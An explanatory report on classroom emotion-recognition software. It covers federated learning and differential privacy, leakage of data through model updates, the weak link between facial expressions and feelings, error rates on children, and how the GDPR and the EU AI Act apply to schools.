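The total can still reveal information about individuals. Anyone who knows what B and C contributed can subtract it to find A's contribution, and a server could learn about A by comparing a round that included A with one that didn't. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, note that secure aggregation alone does not stop some attacks, such as testing whether a particular person's data helped to train a model. Designers therefore usually add differential privacy.

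Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of outcomes S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one person can change the result. δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that would exceed the limit set by ε.

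Suppose someone inspects the finished model and guesses whether a particular student took part in training. If she had not, he would wrongly guess "yes" 10 per cent of the time. If she did, then ignoring δ, he can guess "yes" at most 11.1 per cent of the time with ε = 0.1, so he learns almost nothing. With ε = 1 the limit is 27.2 per cent. With ε = 3 it is 95.5 per cent, which is hardly any protection.

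A school should also ask whether the privacy guarantee covers all of a student's clips together or only each clip separately. If ε is 0.1 for each clip and a student contributes 20 clips, the guarantee for that student can weaken to ε = 2, which raises the factor e^ε from 1.1 to 7.4. Each further round of training on those clips weakens the guarantee again.

Even a strong differential privacy guarantee covers only what a student contributes to the shared model. It does not cover the emotion reading her teacher receives, because a useful reading has to depend heavily on her face, and differential privacy is designed to prevent that. It also does not stop a model trained entirely on other children from being used to infer her emotions.

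### The Moodle trial

Luján-Mora's trial, which reported gains in participation and performance, took place in a university technology faculty in Ecuador. The researchers selected 150 of its roughly 650 students, aged 18 to 25, and 20 teachers took part. Students used their own phones, tablets and laptops. The software analysed their faces, their voices and what they wrote in Moodle, then combined the three results. The models were first trained on public collections of images, recordings and text, and each device then refined them in three to five rounds of local training.

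The reported F1 score is 86 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This figure doesn't show how well the system recognised emotions from faces, because four of the six emotions in the results (stress, motivation, anxiety and frustration) came from voice or text. The other two, happiness and sadness, were among the face classifier's six labels, but disgust, another of those labels, isn't in the results. The simple average of the six F1 scores is 83 per cent, so the headline figure may give more weight to common emotions. Anxiety and frustration, which a teacher might most want to know about, scored lowest, at 77 and 79 per cent.

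The researchers measured the gains by comparing Moodle logs and final grades from the semester before the system was introduced with those from a semester after. The average engagement score, which counted forum activity, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5 to 77.6, and average performance rose from 71.2 to 79.7. The advertised increases of 15 and 12 per cent are therefore gains of 10.1 and 8.5 points.

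The study had no comparison group without the software in the second semester, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and cannot establish cause. Teachers also used the stress reports to adjust workloads around the mid-term exams, and lighter work could raise grades even if students learned no more.

The design was meant to show teachers only the mood of the class. However, the sample instructor screen shows a single forum post with the detected emotion, such as anxiety, and a confidence score. The researchers say this preserves the student's anonymity, but a teacher may well recognise the writer from the post's content, and other students can presumably see the author's name in the forum.

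The researchers must have received more than the model updates, because one of their charts plots each student's performance against the emotion the system detected most often in that student. They also hold a data set of "sensitive emotional information" that other researchers can apply to use. The software kept the video on the device, as promised, but the emotional record left it. Students could withdraw and have their data deleted, though deleting a clip doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

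### Detecting wandering minds

*Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects mind wandering, disengagement or boredom in online learners. The learner's laptop turns webcam video into measurements of expression and gaze, trains a model on them, and sends only the model updates.

The experiment tested federated training on five existing video collections, cut into ten-second clips. It treated each person as a separate device and held out about a tenth of the people for testing. The devices were simulated, and all the data sat on one central server. The experiment therefore shows how well federated training works, but not that a deployed system would keep students' data on their devices.

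The table gives F1 scores in per cent. "Chance" is the score to expect from guessing.

| Collection | State detected | People | Chance | Central training | Federated averaging | Best of six federated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Mind wandering | 130 | 30.1 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Korea | Mind wandering | 15 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Germany | Mind wandering | 77 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
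| EngageNet | Disengagement | 99 | 31.1 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 61.6 |
| DAiSEE | Boredom | 112 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

Federated averaging beat central training on four of the five collections, but none of the differences exceeds the spread between repeated runs. The last column also overstates how well federated learning performs, because it picks the best of six methods for each collection. The safest reading is that keeping the data apart reduced accuracy little or not at all. Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education*, found a slight loss when they predicted grades and dropout from student records split among three simulated institutions, and the loss was larger in the smaller data set, of 395 students. They did not test how much privacy the method provided.

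Accuracy was low with every training method. On the Korean videos, which people recorded at home, federated averaging had a precision of 13.4 per cent, so about 87 of every 100 alerts would have been false. Bodonhelyi and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could distract learners and that attackers could target the devices or the server. They leave secure aggregation and differential privacy to future work.

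### What an update can give away

An update describes how the model should change to fit its training examples, so it contains information about them. The simplest case is a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. If a neuron responds to only one image, the update for each of its connections equals the pixel's brightness multiplied by some number c. The update for the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, is c itself. If two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and c is 0.5, the update contains 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Dividing the first two by the third recovers the image.

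When a device trains on many images at once, the update it sends to the server combines their contributions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that the server can recover one image from a neuron that responded only to that image, then subtract its contribution from the update, which exposes others. They recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128 without tampering with the training. Their method needs a fully connected first layer and an update from a single training step.

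Other attacks start with a random picture. The attacker computes the update that picture would have caused, then adjusts the picture until its update matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this approach on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They found it unlikely to reconstruct images in realistic set-ups, even when a device trained on one image at a time. One of the three detectors became vulnerable, but only when devices trained it in an unusual mode. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software. An earlier review by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also found the threat to practical systems limited.

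These results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks depend on different networks and training methods. Neither classroom system meets the conditions for the near-perfect attack. The Moodle face classifier starts with small filters that slide over the image, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues' devices make eight passes through their data before sending anything. But neither team tested its system for leaks.

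Bodonhelyi and colleagues' model also learns from measurements of the face, so a leak would expose those measurements and not a photograph. The measurements could still identify a particular student. In *Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking*, Rehman, Dæhlen and colleagues (2025) trained a program on students' eye movements in two levels of a game, then used it to identify who was playing the third. It was right 63 per cent of the time, apparently with nine students to choose from, while guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

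Valadi and colleagues assumed that the server follows the rules and only looks at what it receives. A dishonest operator could send out a model altered to make updates leak more. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes software that checks the incoming model for signs of tampering before training starts, and its developers argue that such checks remove most of the danger. On a student's laptop, though, the vendor that runs the server would probably also write the app that does the checking.

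Some defences make the model less accurate. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, found that the standard method of private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, greatly reduced leakage but moderately reduced accuracy. A variant that kept the model accurate did not stop reconstruction. Secure aggregation leaves the average unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy, but the laptops have to coordinate their random numbers even when some go offline.

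Regulators have warned that federated learning may expose personal data. Two Swedish healthcare providers used it to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's data-protection authority, which had fined the Skellefteå school board, concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract. The project was not extended, though the authority has since become more favourable to federated learning. The EDPS advises against assuming that model updates or the finished model are anonymous.

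### The reading can leave without the video

Suppose a student does her homework on a laptop that analyses her face, deletes every frame and sends "bored, 0.7" to her teacher. Her picture never leaves the laptop, but the school still gets the reading the software was installed to produce. What leaves the laptop depends on whether the vendor trains its model on students' data and, separately, on who receives the readings.

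| Design | Video | Model updates | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, teacher sees readings | Stays | None | Go to the school |
| Federated learning, teacher sees readings | Stays | Go to the server | Go to the school |
| Federated learning, only the student sees readings | Stays | Go to the server | Stay |
| Finished model, only the student sees readings | Stays | None | Stay |

The first two designs protect the student from anyone who wants the footage, including a vendor that would like to reuse it. This matters because a camera at home may also film her bedroom or a younger brother. But her feelings are about as exposed as they would be if her school held encrypted readings of them and the key. Whether local analysis escapes the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools is a separate, legal question.

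### Whose device it is

A school that issues laptops to students usually owns them and holds the administrator account. Common management software lets the school's technicians install programs, change permissions and push updates over the internet. The student may not be able to remove the emotion-reading app or refuse it access to the camera. A vendor's promise that readings stay on the laptop covers only the current version and settings, and either could change overnight.

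Schools have used this kind of control over cameras before. In 2010 a family sued the Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, for remotely taking pictures through the webcams of laptops it had lent to students. The district said the feature was for finding lost and stolen computers, and it settled the case later that year.

A student who owns her laptop has more control, but not complete control. Students in the Moodle trial used their own devices and installed nothing, because the course website delivered the software. A website can send new code each time someone opens the page, so its operator can change what the software does without touching the laptop. The student can still refuse the camera in her browser, cover the lens or use another computer.

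A parent could first disconnect the laptop from the internet and run the app. If readings still appear, the analysis happens on the laptop, but the app could still store the readings and send them when the connection returns.

The next step would be to measure how much data the laptop sends. Video at one megabit per second would come to about 338 megabytes in a 45-minute lesson, which would stand out in a home router's records. One student's 2,700 readings, with seven scores each, take up about 76 kilobytes, less than many photographs on a web page. A parent might therefore notice an app sending video but not one sending every emotion reading. Encryption in transit makes the check harder, because it hides the contents from the family as well as from eavesdroppers.

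Parents would do better to ask for an independent test. The school could publish what the app sends, who can change its settings, and a log of every remote change. A testing laboratory with administrator access could run the app on a spare laptop, feed it a recording of an actor, and look for the resulting readings in the school's and vendor's systems. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after each update and confirm that students' laptops run the version it tested.

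### When only the student sees the reading

The most protective design uses a finished model, runs on a device the student controls and shows the readings only to her.

The closest large trial was of attention monitoring. In *IntelliEye*, Robal, Zhao and colleagues (2018) offered their software to 2,612 people taking an open online course over 74 days. The program checked four times a second whether a face was in front of the webcam, and also tracked mouse movements and whether the video was visible. If these signals suggested that the learner had stopped paying attention, the program alerted only her, for example with a sound. The analysis stayed on her computer.

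About 78 per cent of the learners had suitable equipment, but 67 per cent of those were reluctant to allow the tracking. Many mentioned privacy or doubted that the tool would be useful. Roughly a quarter of all the learners were both able and willing to use it. Local processing did not persuade most people who could freely say no, although some may not have known or believed that the video stayed on their devices.

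The learners who did use it triggered an inattention episode every 36 seconds on average. Those who received more disruptive alerts had fewer episodes than those who received milder ones. This shows that they adapted to the software, but they may only have learned to keep their faces in view, like students who pose for a classroom camera.

The program also sent usage logs to the researchers so that they could evaluate it, although it could have worked without them. Any school that wants proof of results will be tempted to collect data too, and the logs could break the promise that no one but the student knows.

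The software's responses can also reveal the readings. A warning sound is private at home, but in a classroom everyone who heard it would know that someone had drifted off. If a tutoring program gives easier questions whenever it detects confusion, a teacher who sees the questions can work out when the student was confused. A strictly private system would also have to keep the software's responses out of the teacher's records, which would make the program less useful to the teacher.

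A fair trial could avoid collecting emotion readings. Researchers would randomly switch on the emotion feedback for half of the students, then compare marks on a test graded by people who don't know who had it. They would need only each student's group and mark. They would need about 400 students in each group to detect a gain of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest but useful. A third group, given feedback based on clicks instead of faces, would show whether the camera added any benefit.

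The trial should also test whether students want to keep the software. After the trial, each laptop could report whether the software was still on, using secure aggregation so that the school learned only the total. If most students had switched it off once nobody could tell who had, the school would have little reason to keep offering it.

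## Whether the readings are accurate enough to keep about a child

If the software records a girl as bored when she was worrying about her mother's operation, only she knows the entry is wrong. A school that stores readings therefore has to justify keeping claims about children that it usually cannot check.

### What the law means by accurate

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for their purpose, and must be able to show that they comply.

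In the legal analysis *Teaching without emotions*, the Polish data-protection lawyer Kupiec argues that the accuracy principle requires data to be good enough for the controller's purpose, not perfect. By that standard, a rough guess might be enough to make a teacher repeat an explanation, but not to go into a report to parents. Kupiec points out that software can capture a smile or a frown, but that the inference from that to boredom or contempt is hard to verify. He considers compliance "very hard to defend" even for the medical and safety uses that the EU's AI Act still allows in schools. Recital 44 of the Act also cites unreliability as a reason for banning other uses.

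When anyone uses an entry such as "bored, 0.7" at 10.14 as evidence about a child, its accuracy depends on whether she was bored at that time. A school could reply that the entry is accurate because the classifier did produce that output, but this makes it accurate only as a record of the output, just as a teacher's written opinion is accurate as a record of what she thought. If the model's confidence matches how often it is right, about three in ten labels scored 0.7 will be wrong. Someone reading a database that keeps the label but not the score would not see this.

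### How often faces match feelings

Most emotion classifiers assume that a particular face goes with a particular feeling, such as a scowl with anger or a pout with sadness. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues tested that assumption against more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Most of the current dispute starts from their review.

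A meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies, covering 4,487 people, found that people made the expected face in an average of 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with a range from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the face and the emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of the studies did not report how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion, so the rate of false alarms is largely unknown.

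The results for children are similar. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers filmed families at home for four days. In situations that the researchers classed as anger, such as quarrels with siblings and arguments over homework, the children scowled only 16.2 per cent of the time. They raised their voices 42 per cent of the time and whined about 21 per cent. Children also learn early to hide what they feel. Preschoolers who received a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, smiled and thanked the adult who gave it. Software would probably have scored those smiles as happiness.

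Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 in the studies that measured the complete predicted expression. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that their data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to real-world behaviour and found regularities across cultures, according to their abstract, which Bownds (2020) reproduces in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*.

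Both sides could be right, because an association can be large by the standards of psychology and still be a poor guide to what one child feels. Suppose half the pupils in a group are angry, half are scowling, and the correlation between the two is 0.31. Then 65.5 per cent of the scowling pupils would be angry, compared with 50 per cent if scowling were unrelated to anger. A school that wrote "angry" in the file of every scowling pupil would be wrong for about a third of them. Evidence that people smile in similar situations around the world doesn't help much either, because it is about the situations people were in, not what each person felt.

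### What a score above 90 per cent measures

Researchers usually test a classifier on images that people have already labelled and count how often it gives the same label. A score of 93 per cent means that the software matched the labellers on 93 of every 100 images. If the labellers mistook concentration for anger, software that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer the word "agreement" to "accuracy".

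Labellers also agree more easily when they have few words to choose from. People who must pick from a short list of emotions often call a scowling face angry. In experiments where they could match the face to other stories, they called it "determined" or "puzzled". A teacher would expect a pupil halfway through a hard sum to look that way, but the seven categories of the Hanoi school system include neither word.

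In Hanoi, Nguyen and colleagues had software classify the faces first, and educational psychologists then reviewed its suggestions, with a compulsory review where the software was unsure. The psychologists agreed well with one another, but the suggestions may have influenced them, which is a further weakness in the labels. The labelling procedure did not include asking the pupils how they felt.

Software can agree with the labellers much more often than it is right about the feeling. Suppose it agrees with them on 93 per cent of images, and they are right about the feeling on 60 per cent. The software could then be right on anything from 53 to 67 per cent of the images, depending on where the mistakes fall. The 60 per cent is only an assumption, but without a figure like it, a school cannot tell what 93 per cent agreement means for its pupils.

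In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) recorded 232 videos of people doing tasks designed to provoke emotion and asked those people what they had felt. Neither the 1,383 human observers nor a commercial classifier inferred those feelings accurately. This is also a problem for critics who would rather rely on teachers to read students' faces, although teachers can ask students how they feel.

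### Children's faces and classroom footage

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five widely used emotion classifiers, all trained almost entirely on adults, on pictures and videos of children. The classifiers matched the labels 66 to 96 per cent of the time on posed studio portraits, and 49 to 64 per cent of the time on more natural portraits of children aged two to eight. On videos of children reacting spontaneously, moving and talking as pupils do, they matched the labels 30 to 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34 per cent.

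All five classifiers appear to do much better on posed faces than on natural ones, whatever the age. They scored only 44 to 68 per cent on everyday pictures of adults, so the results for children do not prove that the software is worse at reading children than adults. The two sets of pictures also differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues trained their system on pupils and report better results in real classrooms, but the system was less accurate for older pupils. They suggest that older pupils show their feelings less openly, partly because restraint in formal settings is the norm in Vietnam. The table shows their results alongside the group differences that Hallmen and colleagues measured.

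| Comparison | Agreement with labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, secondary and high school pupils | 87.3, 84.8 and 82.2 per cent | Nguyen and colleagues |
| White, Black and South Asian children | 61, 60 and 53 per cent | Hallmen and colleagues |
| Mouth closed and mouth open | 69 and 46 per cent | Hallmen and colleagues |

The lower score for South Asian children rests on only ten children, so Hallmen and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The effect of an open mouth is much better established. All five classifiers tended to label a dropped jaw as surprise, and accuracy remained lower after the researchers adjusted for the different mix of emotions in the open- and closed-mouth groups. Pupils open their mouths to answer questions, yawn or whisper to friends. Accuracy also fell by about six points when children looked away from the camera, which pupils do whenever they read or write.

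Neither study measured accuracy for disabled pupils, which is a serious gap because some defenders have those pupils particularly in mind.

Retraining can fix some of the error. Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on labelled pictures of children, which raised agreement on the natural portraits to between 81 and 87 per cent. Pictures of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain. However, the improvement mostly disappeared on a different collection of children's faces, so they advise collecting examples from the population that will use the system. A school that wanted better readings would therefore have to photograph its own pupils and have someone label their emotions. It would then hold more sensitive data about them, and the software would only agree better with the labellers.

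### When 85 per cent is right and most warnings are wrong

Suppose software looks for confused students in a group of 100, of whom 10 are confused. It catches 85 per cent of the confused students but also flags 15 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 8.5 confused students and 13.5 who are following perfectly well, or 22 in all. The share of flags that are right is:

8.5 / (8.5 + 13.5) ≈ 0.39

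About 61 per cent of the flags are wrong. The software still classifies 85 per cent of the students correctly, the figure a vendor would probably quote. A program that never flagged anyone would be right for 90 per cent of them.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common confusion is. If 40 students out of 100 were confused, 79 per cent of the flags would be right, but if only two were, about 10 per cent would be. Reports of rare states such as fear are therefore the most likely to be false. For 90 per cent of the flags to be right when 10 per cent of students are confused, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 per cent of the others.

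At the same rates, a school that stored all 81,000 readings from one lesson with a class of 30 would hold 17,820 flags for confusion, of which 10,935 would be false. Each child would have about 365 false flags on average.

Flagging a student only when two readings agree would raise the share of correct flags to 78 per cent if the errors were independent. But a child whose face looks cross at rest, or who sits in bad light, will probably trigger the same error every time, and each repetition will make her record look more convincing.

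Whether 39 per cent is good enough depends on what the school does with the flag. If a teacher checks on a flagged pupil, a wrong flag wastes a few seconds, and she is nearly four times as likely to find a confused pupil as she would be by picking one at random. If the school stores the flags, most of its records of confusion will be false.

### A false record or a deeper intrusion

Critics use these figures to argue that a reading is objectionable whether it is right or wrong, because the school either holds a false statement about a child or has learned something she may have chosen not to show. Better software only moves children from the first situation to the second. In the example above, 13.5 students acquire a false record and 8.5 have their confusion revealed.

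Kupiec argues that the main reason for the European ban is the power schools have over students, which even perfect accuracy would not change. He is responding to some commentators' worry that a ban based on the technology's unreliability will lose its justification once the technology improves.

The dilemma is strongest for sadness or fear, which many pupils want to keep private. It is weaker for confusion, because most pupils would not mind a teacher, whose job is to help them, noticing that they were stuck. A correct reading of confusion is only a slight intrusion if it leads to help and nobody keeps it. A defender can therefore escape the dilemma by limiting what the software looks for and how long the results are kept, but not by making the software more accurate.

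### Whether class averages tolerate error

Nguyen and colleagues make the usual defence of imperfect readings, that their results are reliable enough for managing a whole class but not for adjusting the treatment of individual students. Their four class-level labels matched the judgement of trained observers 88 per cent of the time.

Averaging cancels errors that fall equally in both directions, but the errors in the confusion example do not. In a class of 30 with three confused pupils, the software would flag 6.6 on average, more than twice the true number. A teacher who knew the error rates could correct for this, but chance would still typically move the count up or down by about two. If the number of confused pupils rose from three to 12, the expected number of flags would rise from 6.6 to 12.9, which the teacher would probably notice. Class totals are therefore useful for spotting a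 large change during a lesson, but a teacher could not reliably tell from them whether three pupils were confused or five.

The calculation assumes that the software misreads each pupil independently, but in a real class many pupils do the same thing at once. The classifiers that Hallmen and colleagues tested wrongly read 6 to 14 per cent of closed-mouth faces as surprised, but 22 to 51 per cent of open-mouth faces. At those rates, two to four pupils in a silent class of 30 would be wrongly read as surprised, rising to four to ten if half the class were talking. The class average would change because the pupils had started a discussion, and averaging over more pupils wouldn't remove the error.

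The formula that turns readings into a class label can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give their cut-off points twice, in opposite orders. In one passage a class score above 0.64 means active participation, and in another a score of 0.64 or more means that the class is disengaged. The weights fit the second version better, since anger and fear count for more than a neutral face, but that version could label a happy class disengaged. If the software read every pupil as happy with 95 per cent confidence, the raw score would be 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is above the cut-off. The paper then rescales the score without giving a formula, and this might change the label.

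A wrong class label mainly affects the teacher. The Hanoi system got "disengaged" right least often, at 78.5 per cent, and that is the label most likely to interest an inspector. The researchers concede that apparent anger or sadness may reflect "productive struggle" with a difficult problem, and they recommend that schools do not use the system to evaluate teachers.

### Contesting a reading after the video is gone

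Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 18 lets them stop most uses of the data while the controller checks its accuracy. Both rights are hard to use against an emotion reading, especially once the video has been deleted.

Suppose a student's file records her as "bored, 0.7" at 10.14 on a Tuesday, and she says she was not. If the school had kept the video, a member of staff might see that she was reading the textbook on her desk, or that the software had attached another child's face to her name, and the school could correct the entry. If the system deleted the frame a second later, as privacy advocates would generally want, only the reading remains, and neither the student nor the school can show whether it was right.

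Video would settle only some disputes about a reading. It could show that a student was yawning, but not whether she was bored or had slept badly. To correct that kind of error, she would have to tell the school how she felt, and she might leave the false entry in place rather than explain that her parents were separating.

To keep a short encrypted clip of each disputed moment, a school would have to film and store everything, because it cannot know in advance which readings students will dispute. The clips might also show students sitting nearby. The school could instead record the software version, the confidence score and what the class was doing. These details would help an expert find a systematic fault, though they wouldn't reveal much about a single frame.

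The simplest rule for a disputed reading is to accept the student's word. The GDPR requires the school, as controller, to show that its data are accurate, and a school with no video and no way to observe a feeling has little evidence to rebut a student's denial. Under this rule, the school would have to delete every reading that a student disputed, including some correct ones, so the remaining record would be of little use for judging anyone. Younger children would also need an adult to tell them that the record existed.

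Deleting the readings along with the video would leave no entry to dispute. But the student would still need a remedy if a teacher had already acted on a reading, for example by moving her to another seat or telling her parents she was bored. With the video and the reading both gone, she would have to contest the teacher's memory of what the screen showed.

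## How European law treats emotional data about students

A school in the European Union that reads emotions from students' faces has to comply with two laws. The GDPR governs how it uses data about people. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, has banned most emotion recognition in education since 2 February 2025. Encryption helps a school comply with parts of the GDPR, but does not exempt it from the ban.

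### When a face counts as sensitive data

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 restricts their use only when the purpose is to identify someone. Software that matches a face against a list of enrolled students clearly has that purpose. A classifier that outputs "bored, 0.7" without identifying the student probably does not, so its output would be ordinary personal data.

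Two schools can record the same moods for the same kinds of named students and face different rules. A school that uses facial recognition to attach the names needs an Article 9 exception for that step, while a school that uses a seating plan may not.

An emotional record can also be sensitive as health data, which Article 4(15) defines as data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. A single "bored" label does not meet this definition, but three months of "sad" labels passed to a counsellor as a possible sign of depression probably would.

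The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has tended to read Article 9 broadly. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about declarations of private interests, it held that data are sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from them. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A school would therefore struggle to argue that its emotion readings are too unreliable to reveal anything about a child's health.

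### Duties that come with every reading

The GDPR still imposes duties on the handling of ordinary personal data. Its definition of personal data, which the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) sets out in full, does not require the information to be true or factual. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a program's comment on a student's mood is hard to distinguish from such comments.

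The school needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6. If consent is invalid because students depend on the school, a state school would probably rely on the ground for tasks in the public interest. It would then have to show that a law gives it the task and that reading faces is necessary for it. Families could object under Article 21, and the school would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue. A private school could rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to weigh them against the students' interests, and Article 6 gives particular weight to those of children.

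Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), also applies, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities published guidelines that list nine warning signs, two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. Classroom emotion recognition has at least four, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, concerns vulnerable people and uses new technology.

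The assessment has to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. Encryption is one of those measures, but a school that uses it still has to explain why it needs to know how the students feel. If the risk remains high after the measures, Article 36 requires the school to consult the regulator before it starts using the system.

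### The Budapest Bank decision

The closest precedent under the GDPR is a 2022 case in which Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about 650,000 euros, over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, the authority found that the bank had breached several key GDPR principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The software had assessed employees as well as customers, and the authority said the bank should have weighed employees' interests separately because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

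The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data under Article 9, but considered that they deserved closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI. The bank lost even though Article 9 did not apply, which weakens any vendor's argument that software faces only light regulation if it never identifies anyone.

A school would probably rely on a different lawful ground from the bank. But students, like the bank's employees, depend on the institution that analyses them, and they cannot end the analysis as a caller can by hanging up.

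### What encryption counts for in the GDPR

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and lists encryption and pseudonymisation as measures to consider. Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and storing the list that links them separately. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system from the start. It mentions pseudonymisation but not encryption, though encryption is an obvious way to comply. It also requires a system to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. A school that encrypts 81,000 readings may therefore satisfy Article 32 and still breach Article 25 if a short quiz would have given the teacher the same information.

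Encryption makes the most practical difference after a breach. Article 34 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(a) lifts that duty if the data are unintelligible to anyone not authorised to access them, for example because they are encrypted. If a thief takes a school's encrypted server, the school may not have to write to families if the key was stored elsewhere, but it probably does if the key was on the same server. Had the GDPR applied, the exemption would not have covered an intrusion like PowerSchool's, because the intruder logged in and could read the records.

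Encryption can also reduce a fine, since Article 83 tells regulators to take a controller's technical measures into account.

Article 6(4), on whether a controller may reuse data for a new purpose, helps defenders most. One factor it lists is the existence of safeguards, "which may include encryption or pseudonymisation", so a school could argue that encryption makes reuse more acceptable. The other factors are the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the school and the student, the nature of the data and the consequences for the student. They weigh heavily against a school that collected readings to help confused students and later used them to decide who may take advanced mathematics.

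Article 6(4) also assumes that the school collected the data lawfully. The six lawful grounds are consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests, so good security does not by itself make the collection lawful.

### Whether a vendor without the key holds personal data

A vendor that stores students' readings in encrypted form, with only the school having the key, might argue that it holds no personal data and that the GDPR therefore does not apply to it. The Court of Justice decided a similar case in September 2025.

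The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

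According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. However, the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, and the court assesses that duty from the controller's point of view. The Single Resolution Board, the controller, therefore had to tell people about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

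A vendor without the key has a better argument than Deloitte had, because Deloitte could read the comments but not the names, while the vendor can read neither the names nor the emotion data. But the argument works only if the vendor never has access to the unencrypted data, so encrypted storage alone is not enough. To make the argument for the whole process, the vendor would need homomorphic encryption or something similar.

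The readings are still personal data for the school, because it holds the key and knows the students. It therefore needs a lawful ground for processing them, has to tell families which companies receive them, and has to answer students who ask for their records.

The law on this point may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a narrower definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this change and want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. A working paper of the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, describes a new Article 29a for the GDPR. It would have the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators, specify when pseudonymisation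 prevents others from identifying people. The Board's opinion could matter more than the ruling for a vendor with encrypted readings.

### The ban in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban by citing the weak science behind such systems, the risk of discrimination, the intrusion into people's rights and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

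The main guide to interpreting the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and available in all the EU's official languages since July 2025, with the reference C(2025) 5052. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the ban means, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

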